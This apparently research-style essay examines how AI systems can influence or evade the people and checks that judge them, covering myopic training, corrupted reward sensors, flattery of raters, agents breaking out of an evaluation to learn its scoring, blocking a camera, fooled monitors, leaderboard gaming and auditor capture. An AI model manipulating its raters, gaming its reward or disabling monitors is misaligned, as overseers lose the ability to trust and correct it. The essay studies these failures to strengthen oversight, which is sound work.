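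An AI could also influence an overseer who judges its actions by imagining where they will lead. Filan raises an objection from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who gives the example of an AI writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines the finished book selling well, and approves without realizing that the book would be propaganda for AI. Myopic training would then reward the first step of a harmful long-term plan. Lindner accepts that such a plan could score well but thinks training is unlikely to find it. The danger is greatest when the overseer can predict that a plan will succeed but not how, which could happen if she relies on a prediction market.

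Follow-up work has so far shown little about how MONA performs with an imperfect overseer. Heath replaced the perfect approval in the grid world with a learned model of approval. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, and an agent that usually fails has little chance to cheat. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each version once. The learned overseer had also been trained to recognize this particular form of cheating, so the result provides little evidence about cheating that nobody can detect. In 2025, Lindner said realistic demonstrations were the follow-up he most wanted to see.

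### Which influences each method removes

The two methods address different problems, as the table shows.

| Form of influence | Judging later | Training one step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim that the person soon discovers | Removes most of the gain | Leaves it, if the overseer believes the claim |
| Flattery with no visible bad result | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Changing someone's standards over many conversations | Leaves it, because the changed person gives the rating | Removes the gain from later ratings |
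| Weakening a later test or blocking a camera | Leaves it | Removes the gain, if approval doesn't depend on the outcome |

MONA does little against a chatbot's flattery because, as Lindner notes, RLHF usually trains on single replies already. The method matters more for agents that work for hours, or for assistants trained on months of conversations with the same person. Heath suggests trying it on recommenders that gradually shift users' tastes, but says an approval signal that captures what is really good for users would be hard to build.

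*MONA* argues against hindsight feedback for very capable systems, because a system rewarded for outcomes can learn to manipulate how those outcomes look. The researchers prefer to address flattery in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools. This seems too cautious for a shopping adviser whose claims a customer can soon check, and hindsight is the better remedy there. But their warning is persuasive for an agent that can alter the evidence of its own success.

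A developer can't get both protections just by using delayed ratings as MONA's approval. If a user rates the first conversation after another month of conversations, her rating depends on what the system has done to her since, and training again rewards early steps that make her easier to please.

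## Which sources of feedback are hardest for the judged system to influence?

Delayed ratings and one-step training still need a person or program to give the score. Developers can choose this judge, and some judges are much harder to influence than others. But no choice of judge helps unless developers can assume something about how feedback goes wrong.

### When any feedback may be false

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house robot that gets the highest possible reward when it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its reward sensor. As far as the robot can tell, showering might really be that valuable, and the reward for baking cakes might be the false one.

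Their proof pairs every possible world with a mirror image. If the true reward for a situation $s$ is $R(s)$, between 0 and 1, the mirror world's true reward is $1-R(s)$, and its sensor errs in just the way that makes the readings identical. The robot sees the same data in both worlds and so behaves the same way. Over $t$ steps, its true rewards in the two worlds always satisfy

$$G_{\text{world}}+G_{\text{mirror}}=t.$$

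A robot can't tell which of two worlds it is in, and if it earns 90 points out of 100 in one, it earns 10 in the other. Regret is the true reward a system loses compared with one that knows which world it is in. Under the theorem, if any feedback may be false in any way, every system's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible system.

Limiting the number of corrupt situations isn't enough. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns the reward for showering only while it is in the shower, so no other reading can contradict the false one. A user who rates her own conversation with a chatbot is in a similar position.

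The robot can learn the true rewards if it also gets readings from elsewhere, for instance by asking someone in the kitchen whether it should be showering. For each situation, it needs a reading from at least one place known to be reliable, or from more than $2q$ places of which at most $q$ are corrupt. If two may be corrupt, five are enough, because the three correct readings outnumber the two false ones. Everitt and colleagues suggest getting readings from careful evaluations in a secure laboratory, or from stories about human life, which describe situations the system isn't in.

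The theorem assumes that all uncorrupted sources agree, but honest people often disagree. Everitt and colleagues note that the assumption suits faulty sensors better than human misjudgement. Developers can therefore use the theorem as a guide to what to look for in human feedback, but not as a guarantee.

### Five tests for a source

- What does the system know about the judge? A chatbot with notes on a user can fit its flattery to her. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, found in August 2026 that agents had broken out of an evaluation largely to learn how it was scored.
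- Can the system reach the judge? A rater has to read the answer she is judging, but a system can't alter an opinion that somebody wrote down last year.
- Can the judge be changed? A person's standards may shift over months of use, whereas a proof checker applies the same rules to its millionth proof as to its first.
- Does the judge share errors with other sources? Five sources that fail together offer little more protection than one.
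- Does the result feed back into training? If it does, training can find whatever the judge misses, even if the judge never changes.

The table applies these tests to nine sources as developers typically use them.

| Source | Knowledge of the judge | Reach | Change | Shared errors | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checkers and unit tests | Often complete | Only through the submitted work | Only through bugs | Copies of the same checker | Often direct |
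| Physical outcomes | Partial | Through sensors and reports | The measurement, not the fact | Few | Often slow |
| Records made before deployment | High if the system trained on them | None | None | Records from the same people or period | Often direct |
| Blinded paid raters | General habits | Through the answers they read | Some | Raters with similar instructions | Direct |
| Expert testers | Usually little | Through long sessions | Some | Colleagues with similar training | Mostly through release decisions |
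| Users | High if the system has memory | Constant | Most, over months | Other users of the same system | Often direct |
| Public vote leaderboards | High if developers collect votes | Through the answers shown | Little in one vote | Users' ratings | Through choice of version |
| AI judges | High if training queries them often | Through the answers they read | Only if retrained | Models with similar training | Often direct |
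| Monitors kept out of training | Little if kept secret | Sometimes enough to disable them | Little | AI judges built on the same model | None directly |

### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI can write a proof for a small program, called the kernel, to check. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI invents nonsense, because the checker will reject any invalid proof. Eloquence won't help the AI get an invalid proof accepted, and reading the kernel's code will help only if the code has a bug.

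In July 2026, Lean's proof checker failed. The release notes of Lean (2026) describe a bug that let a malicious program trick the kernel into accepting a proof of any statement, including false ones. Somebody had used AI to produce a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers, that exploited the bug. This bug was much easier to repair than a bias in human raters would be. Lean's developers issued a fix an hour after receiving the report, according to an account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

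People still have to choose which statement the kernel checks. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an AI model, about 45% of them with some Lean code. It withdrew three within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. But for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. One paper gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and the post's author has no reason to expect the other results to fail.

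A formal statement can also differ from the intended one. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns the equation $a^n+b^n=c^n$ for exponents of 3 or more. The version looks right but is false, because zero is a natural number in Lean and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. An expert can easily spot such an error in two lines, but the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which an AI system recently proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions carefully. An AI that writes both the statement and the proof can't influence the kernel, but it may mislead people about what the kernel has checked.

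Software has the same problem. In *Lean*, a March 2026 talk, Lean's chief architect de Moura (2026) described how a general-purpose AI had translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. The programming blog kirancodes then reported two bugs, one of which a small malformed ZIP file could trigger. Both lay outside what the proofs covered, as a reader noted in the discussion of *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026). One was in supporting code that the proofs assumed to be correct, and nobody had written a specification that ruled out the other.

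Unit tests check even less, because they cover only the inputs that someone chose. No checker can assess a condolence note. The sources that are hardest to influence measure only narrow properties, so a developer who relied on them alone would again depend on the incomplete proxies that continual correction was supposed to fix.

### Outcomes and old records

Physical outcomes can reveal what a specification left out, as the zlib bugs did when the program processed a malformed file. They can also correct people's first impressions, as they did for misled customers in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment. But a system may be able to interfere with how those outcomes are measured, as the box-pushing agent did by blocking its camera.

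A system can't alter records made before its deployment if the developer stores them safely. Cheng and colleagues used a similar source when they compared chatbots' advice with verdicts forum users had already reached. However, a model may have memorized such records in training, and the records can't include complaints about failures nobody had yet seen. A system that controls which records it sees could also be misled by a biased selection. Everitt and colleagues imagine a system that finds a place where it receives only stories about its own greatness.

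### Raters, testers and users

Paid raters are harder to target than users, but they often have a loose hold on their own judgements, as Wu's choice-blindness experiment suggests.

Expert testers can look for evidence that doesn't come from the system's own account of its work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes a project to put a proof of the theorem into a form that computers can check. Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at the resulting 13 million lines of code. The author's own computer ran out of memory. Anthropic gave the author temporary access to a much larger machine, and the author refused to make any claims about the result until the code had compiled there. A chatbot's manner is harder to judge, and OpenAI's testers had no equivalent of a compiler to back up their unease about GPT-4o in April 2025.

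User feedback does worst on the five tests, especially when a chatbot remembers the user. But users see failures that laboratories wouldn't think to test for, so developers can't ignore their feedback.

### The leaderboard dispute

Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, scores models by asking visitors to choose between two unnamed ones. Hiding the names keeps voters from favouring a brand, but developers can still learn what voters like. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the platform's data. It also found that some companies tested many versions privately and published only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models.

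Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because the highest score is partly luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena, as the company is now called, replied that the difference was within the margin of error. That is true, but a developer that reports only the higher score benefits from that error.

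Arena's better reply was that the gain from luck shrinks as new votes arrive. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and objected that a simulation in the paper used an arbitrary figure for how much scores vary. The paper also describes that simulation inconsistently, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and 50 points from 20 in another. Arena was probably right that luck alone had little lasting effect. For companies that had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena also promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes arrived.

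New votes don't remove an advantage gained by learning voters' tastes. In spring 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena's leaderboard. Users found that the public version lacked the experimental one's expressive, emoji-filled style, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model for human preference. The Decoder reported that the uncustomized version did much worse. More votes would have confirmed the experimental version's rank, because voters did prefer it.

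The two sides also disagree about what the votes are for. LMArena's operators said that if testing helps companies satisfy millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This is a fair defence if the goal is to produce answers people like when they vote, but not if votes are a proxy for accuracy or lasting usefulness. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, which goes too far because voters can reject an answer they know to be wrong. Singh and colleagues also had an interest in the dispute, because several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

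A small number of votes can change a leaderboard's rankings. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that about a thousand dishonest votes could shift the rankings in a simulation without defences. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reported that removing less than 0.3% of the ratings is enough to change the leader on most ranking platforms.

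### AI judges and withheld monitors

Developers increasingly use AI judges to replace or supplement human raters. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia et al., 2026) cites evidence that these judges tend to favour longer answers, answers shown first and answers from models similar to themselves. A model can therefore influence such a judge by learning to write longer answers, even if they are no more persuasive.

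Adding some human ratings to many AI ratings doesn't generally remove the AI judge's bias. Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer answer in 60% of 10,000 comparisons, and people prefer it in 50% of another 500. Pooling the two sets gives 59.5%. Xia and colleagues instead have the AI judge rate the human-rated comparisons too. If it prefers the longer answer in 62% of those, its estimated bias is 12 percentage points, and subtracting that from 60% gives a corrected estimate of 48%. Their full method applies this kind of correction to the training objective and adjusts for differences between the two sets of answers. It did better than pooling in their experiments.

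The method treats human ratings as the truth. If people and the AI judge reward flattery equally, the estimated bias is zero and the flattery remains. An AI filter can also replace one bad behaviour with another. The simulated booking assistant stopped lying but steered users away from booking instead.

A monitor kept out of training avoids some of this, because the system gets no reward for evading it. Training against a monitor can make it useless, as Uesato and colleagues found with their tampering detector. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that monitoring systems in real use caught many instances of harmful behaviour by AI agents, but varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. The most advanced models wrote out their reasoning on hard tasks, which gave monitors useful evidence.

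A monitor withheld from training can still let a faulty system through if the developer keeps retraining until a version passes. Suppose every version has the same hidden fault, and the monitor has an independent 95% chance of catching it each time. After 20 versions, the chance that at least one has passed is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The monitor gives more protection if the developer looks for the cause of each alarm instead of discarding the version and trying again.

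### Does mixing sources make them independent?

Everitt and colleagues' majority vote works only if most sources stay honest. Nine judges can tolerate four bad ones, but if five are AI models that learned the same bias from the same data, the vote fails. Correlation reduces the value of a large panel even when its members aren't identical. If $n$ judges are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging them reduces error about as much as averaging

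$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges would. With a correlation of 0.3, ten judges are worth 2.7 independent ones, and no number is worth more than about 3.3.

Sources that look different may share data. ArenaHard, a test that uses an AI judge, draws its questions from Chatbot Arena, and its results have a correlation of 98.6% with the human leaderboard. Singh and colleagues found that training on more Arena data raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that this result was not evidence about human votes. It still shows that a developer should not count success on both ArenaHard and the human leaderboard as two separate confirmations. The same applies to an AI judge trained on users' ratings, which may have learned to give high scores to answers that flatter users.

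Separately written proof checkers come closer to real independence. Lean hosts several, because a disagreement between them can expose a bug that neither would catch alone. One checker, nanoda, didn't have the July 2026 Lean bug but had a different one, and Kumar, who had discovered the Lean bug, showed that a single false proof could exploit both. Independent errors rarely coincide by chance, but an optimizer that searches through enough outputs may find one that gets past every judge at once.

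How a developer combines scores also matters. Suppose five judges each score an honest answer 6 out of 10. Four of them score a flattering answer 5.5, and the fifth, who is easily flattered, scores it 10. The flattering answer has the higher average, 6.4, but the lower median, 5.5. Training on the median would remove the reward for exploiting one weak judge, though not for exploiting a weakness that three of them share.

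When no independent source of feedback exists, Everitt and colleagues suggest choosing at random among high-scoring options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. In their simplest setting, this loses at most about 6% of the maximum reward if at most 0.1% of situations have corrupted rewards and high rewards are common. It works because accurate high scores then far outnumber false ones. It would help less with a chatbot trained on approval, because a large share of its highest-rated answers may be flattery.

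## What do captured regulators and paid auditors show about dependent correctors?

An auditor may see a company's faults and still not report them, because the company decides whether to hire her again. People paid to rate chatbot answers rarely face that pressure, but the institutions that check AI companies may. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem in older industries for decades. In one Indian state, researchers ran an experiment that changed who chose and paid the auditors.

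### How an industry wins over its regulator

Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the industry it oversees at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in 1971, when he argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the paper.

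His example of American oil import quotas shows how an industry can beat a much larger public. He put the cost to the country at $5 billion a year or more, or about $25 per person. Few people will organise to save $25 a year, but a small number of oil companies could gain enough to make lobbying worthwhile. ProMarket (2021), an economics site at the University of Chicago, adds that a compact group of producers can also finance campaigns and reward politicians with jobs after they leave office.

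Stigler tested his theory on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with trains. Across the country, limits were generally stricter where railroads depended on short hauls, and looser where many farmers owned trucks. This pattern fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the railroads or farmers influenced the limits.

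Influence can reach a regulator through at least four channels.

- Information: the regulator needs the industry to explain its own products.
- Careers: an official hopes for a job in the industry later. Nobody has to promise her one, because she can see which of her former colleagues the industry has hired.
- Funding: the industry pays an auditor's fee, or contributes to the campaigns of politicians who control the regulator's budget.
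- Shared outlook: the regulator adopts the industry's view of the world and sincerely believes that she serves the public by advancing the industry's agenda.

In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the concluding chapter of a book on capture, Moss and Carpenter follow the legal scholar James Kwak in calling the last of these cultural capture. It is the closest institutional parallel to an AI system that changes a rater's standards, because the corrector is not offered a bribe and does not lie.

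### Capture that researchers expected and did not find

The evidence on regulatory capture is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. In *Regulatory Capture* (2006), the economist Ernesto Dal Bó reviewed the theory and data and called the evidence on capture's causes and consequences "scarce". When Moss and Carpenter wrote, they thought this was still broadly true, though becoming less so. According to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, critics of the revolving door between government and industry have also relied largely on anecdotes, although researchers now have better data.

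Some famous examples of regulatory capture have turned out to lack evidence. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and later writers blamed the quiet influence of established stations that wanted to keep out competitors. David Moss and Jonathan Decker checked the records and found essentially no evidence of this. Listeners and radio manufacturers had supported the decision too, because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

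Companies influenced the Minerals Management Service, an American agency that oversaw offshore drilling, but Christopher Carrigan found that voters and elected legislators had also pushed it to favour the industry. A decision that benefits a company is therefore weak evidence that the company has captured the regulator. Stigler's most famous line is overstated, according to another essay in ProMarket.

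Moss and Carpenter also distinguish between weak and strong capture. Let $B$ be a regulation's benefits, $K$ its costs and $C$ what the public loses through capture. The regulation is still worth having if

$$B-K-C\geq\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the smallest net benefit that would justify it. Suppose that the benefits are 100, the costs are 60 and $\eta$ is zero. If capture costs the public 15, the regulation still does 25 points of good, so capture is weak. If it costs 50, the public would be better off without the regulation, and capture is strong. They suspect that strong capture is rare.

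By this reasoning, an AI evaluator who depends on the company she evaluates may still be worth having if she finds some faults. But $C$ has to include the harm from people trusting a favourable report and no longer looking for faults themselves.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state's pollution board. The board could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

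Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
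3. Engineering colleges that never audited these plants returned without warning to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked some of the plants that still hired their own auditors, which let the researchers compare the two systems. In the table, "just below the limit" means a reading between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

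| Measure | Plant hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of dust readings were over the limit, while rechecks found that 59% were. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

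Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more pollution at plants that researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. Firms that knew how to measure pollution had been adjusting their reports to suit their clients, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms.

The plants responded to more honest auditing by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, reports a 28% fall in air and water pollutants. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the reduction in air pollution was not statistically significant by itself. The size of the effect also depends partly on a few very dirty plants. When Duflo and colleagues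 capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

Only the dirtiest plants seem to have reduced their pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is because the dirtiest plants had the most reason to fear being penalised after an honest report. When a reading was over ten times the limit, the board threatened to close the plant or had its power cut off in more than 70% of its responses. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so in fewer than 10% of its responses.

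The researchers tested the four reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the new-system plants when the bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus had an effect. They argue that the other reforms depend on each other. A higher fee without rechecks gives an auditor more money for the same false report, and rechecks without random assignment leave her dependent on clients who prefer lenient auditors.

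3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015, three years after the board's leaders approved the reform. But as of 2019 it had not introduced the on-site rechecks, and officials were reading through the audit reports themselves instead. 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, suggests that a shortage of staff or money and the influence of existing auditors may explain this. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the reform works as Gujarat adopted it.

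### Ratings that the borrower pays for

A credit rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Many rating agencies charge the companies whose debt they rate, while others charge the investors who use the ratings. Duflo and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia that compared the ratings that one agency of each kind gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the borrower plausibly had more business at stake.

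The gap grows with the money at stake, which a difference in the agencies' methods wouldn't obviously explain. But nobody assigned companies to agencies at random, and companies that bring in more business may also be harder to rate. The Gujarat experiment is stronger evidence that dependence itself distorts reports, while the ratings study suggests that the problem extends beyond small auditing firms in a state with too few inspectors.

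### Where the comparison with training holds

The pressure on auditors resembles the selection that shapes an AI system in training, except that it acts on the judges rather than the system being judged. Suppose half of all auditors are strict, and each year plants keep every lenient auditor but replace half of the strict ones with auditors chosen at random. After five years, only about 12% of plants have a strict auditor, even though no auditor has changed her standards and no plant has told her what to write. Best-of-$n$ sampling favours flattery in the same way.

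Companies can also plan, as when industry in Gujarat went to court, unsuccessfully, to have the audit requirement thrown out. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings can come to influence users without any such plan. Planning makes companies more dangerous in some ways, because they can try to change the rules as well as influence the auditor, but also easier to deter. A manager who expects a fine may change course, while a training process responds to a penalty only if the developer builds it into the score.

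Training is also much faster. Gujarat's auditors made three visits a year, and an official may spend a decade growing close to an industry. Williams and colleagues' simulated therapy chatbot learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training. A yearly review might be frequent enough to keep an auditor honest, but a model could learn to please its raters long before then.

The biggest difference is what the corrector believes. An auditor who invents a reading knows it is false, so changing her pay can change her report. A flattered or misled rater, however, thinks her judgement is correct. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters earned more for correct verdicts and still accepted many wrong answers. Changing who pays the corrector protects her willingness to report a fault, but she must also be able to recognise it.

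The Gujarat evidence therefore applies more directly to the companies that build AI than to the systems they train. A company that chooses and pays the people who evaluate its models has the same relationship with them as a textile plant has with its auditor.

### Who checks AI companies in late 2026?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has told developers of the most advanced AI to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. If each developer picks its own auditor and negotiates the fee, it will have the same power over that auditor that Gujarat's plants had over their auditors before the reform.

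Hashim and colleagues compare three bills before Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to establish tests for advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in who does the testing. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model is released, while the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

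In July 2026, a Republican and a Democrat proposed requiring independent audits of large AI developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Supporters of independent auditing expect competition to keep the auditors honest. Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom, endorsing an earlier FRONTIER draft, called for a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes", in a statement collected by the site Capitol Releases.

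Competition can discourage honest auditing if the audited company chooses the auditor. In Gujarat, auditors competed on price and could win business by being known as lenient. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even there, but false reporting was still widespread. Accountability for outcomes is the more promising half of Freedman's proposal, provided that somebody can measure them. A verifier who wrongly approves a model may not face the consequences for years, and if the danger is a rare catastrophe, a careless verifier will usually look as good as a careful one.

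Government evaluators would not depend on fees from the companies they assess. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, notes that because there are only about five leading developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. But it warns that a testing requirement constrains developers only to the extent that the government's testing agency has the staff and tools to keep up with new releases.

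An evaluator who works inside a company may also come to share its outlook. She sees its staff every day, needs them to explain the system and may hope to work there later. If the government paid her, the company could not influence her through funding, but those three influences would remain. Rotating evaluators between companies would weaken those ties, though each newcomer would need time to learn how the company's systems work. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months.

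Even unpaid evaluators can depend on a company for access. The Xena blogger needed a computer from Anthropic to check the company's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and a company could be less helpful to a reviewer it disliked. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups called companies' voluntary transparency commitments progress, but said they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The groups want mandatory, independent audits, and accuse AI companies of not being fully open about incidents in which the companies lost control of unreleased models.

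### Influence on the people who write the rules

AI companies also try to shape the law that will decide who audits them. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Anthropic has long described its role in Washington differently, saying that being a leader in AI earns it a place in the discussion and lets it argue for adequate rules.

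Circulating a draft is lobbying, which companies do openly and lawmakers may find informative. It would be evidence of capture if lawmakers adopted the weaker terms against the public's interest. They had not by early December, when members of Congress put forward two bills that Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest yet. The radio case also shows that a rule can suit a company that did nothing to bring it about.

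Campaign money may become a larger influence. Veronica Irwin of the news site Transformer reports that AI-related campaign spending in 2028 is likely to be far larger than in the 2026 midterms. Stigler's theory predicts that such spending will favour the companies, because they are few and have a lot to gain. The theory works less well if AI becomes a voting issue for many people, because the public then has a reason to pay attention.

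### Remedies for people who rate AI systems

Rechecking a random sample is the remedy that transfers most easily. If each result has a 20% chance of being rechecked, an evaluator who falsifies ten results has an 89% chance ($1-0.8^{10}$) of having at least one rechecked. A developer could do the same with chatbot ratings by giving a random fifth of the rated answers to someone with more time and reliable references. That would expose false booking confirmations and persuasive wrong answers. It would do less for personal advice, where no measurement can establish the right answer. The second judge must also not make the same errors as the first.

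A regulator could keep a list of qualified evaluators and draw one at random for each model, so that companies couldn't look for a lenient one. However, few organisations can test the most advanced systems, and learning how one works takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex financial audits, which would probably suit AI companies too. Random selection would also help with user ratings. Users decide for themselves whether to press thumbs-up, but a developer could instead ask a random sample of users for ratings, or have independent raters judge a random sample of conversations.

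An industry can finance its own oversight without deciding who gets the money. All developers could pay into a common fund according to their size, and the regulator could pay each evaluator a fee that covers the real cost of the work. In Gujarat's permanent system, plants still bear the cost of their audits, but they pay a fixed amount and software chooses the auditor.

**Rewarding accuracy** requires a true answer to compare evaluators' findings with, as the pollution rechecks provided. A regulator could plant known faults in a test version of a model and pay evaluators according to how many they find. Without such a check, the bonus rewards evaluators for agreeing with whoever marks their work.

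Gujarat's experience also suggests that evaluators should have to send every report directly to the regulator, including reports on models that an AI company later abandons. In each year of the experiment, roughly 30% of the plants submitted no audit report, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants were among them. An AI company that can decide whether an evaluation is published can likewise withhold a bad result. It could even commission several evaluations and release the most flattering, as some developers did with private versions on Chatbot Arena. If every report went directly to the regulator, the company could no longer hide bad results by withholding them.
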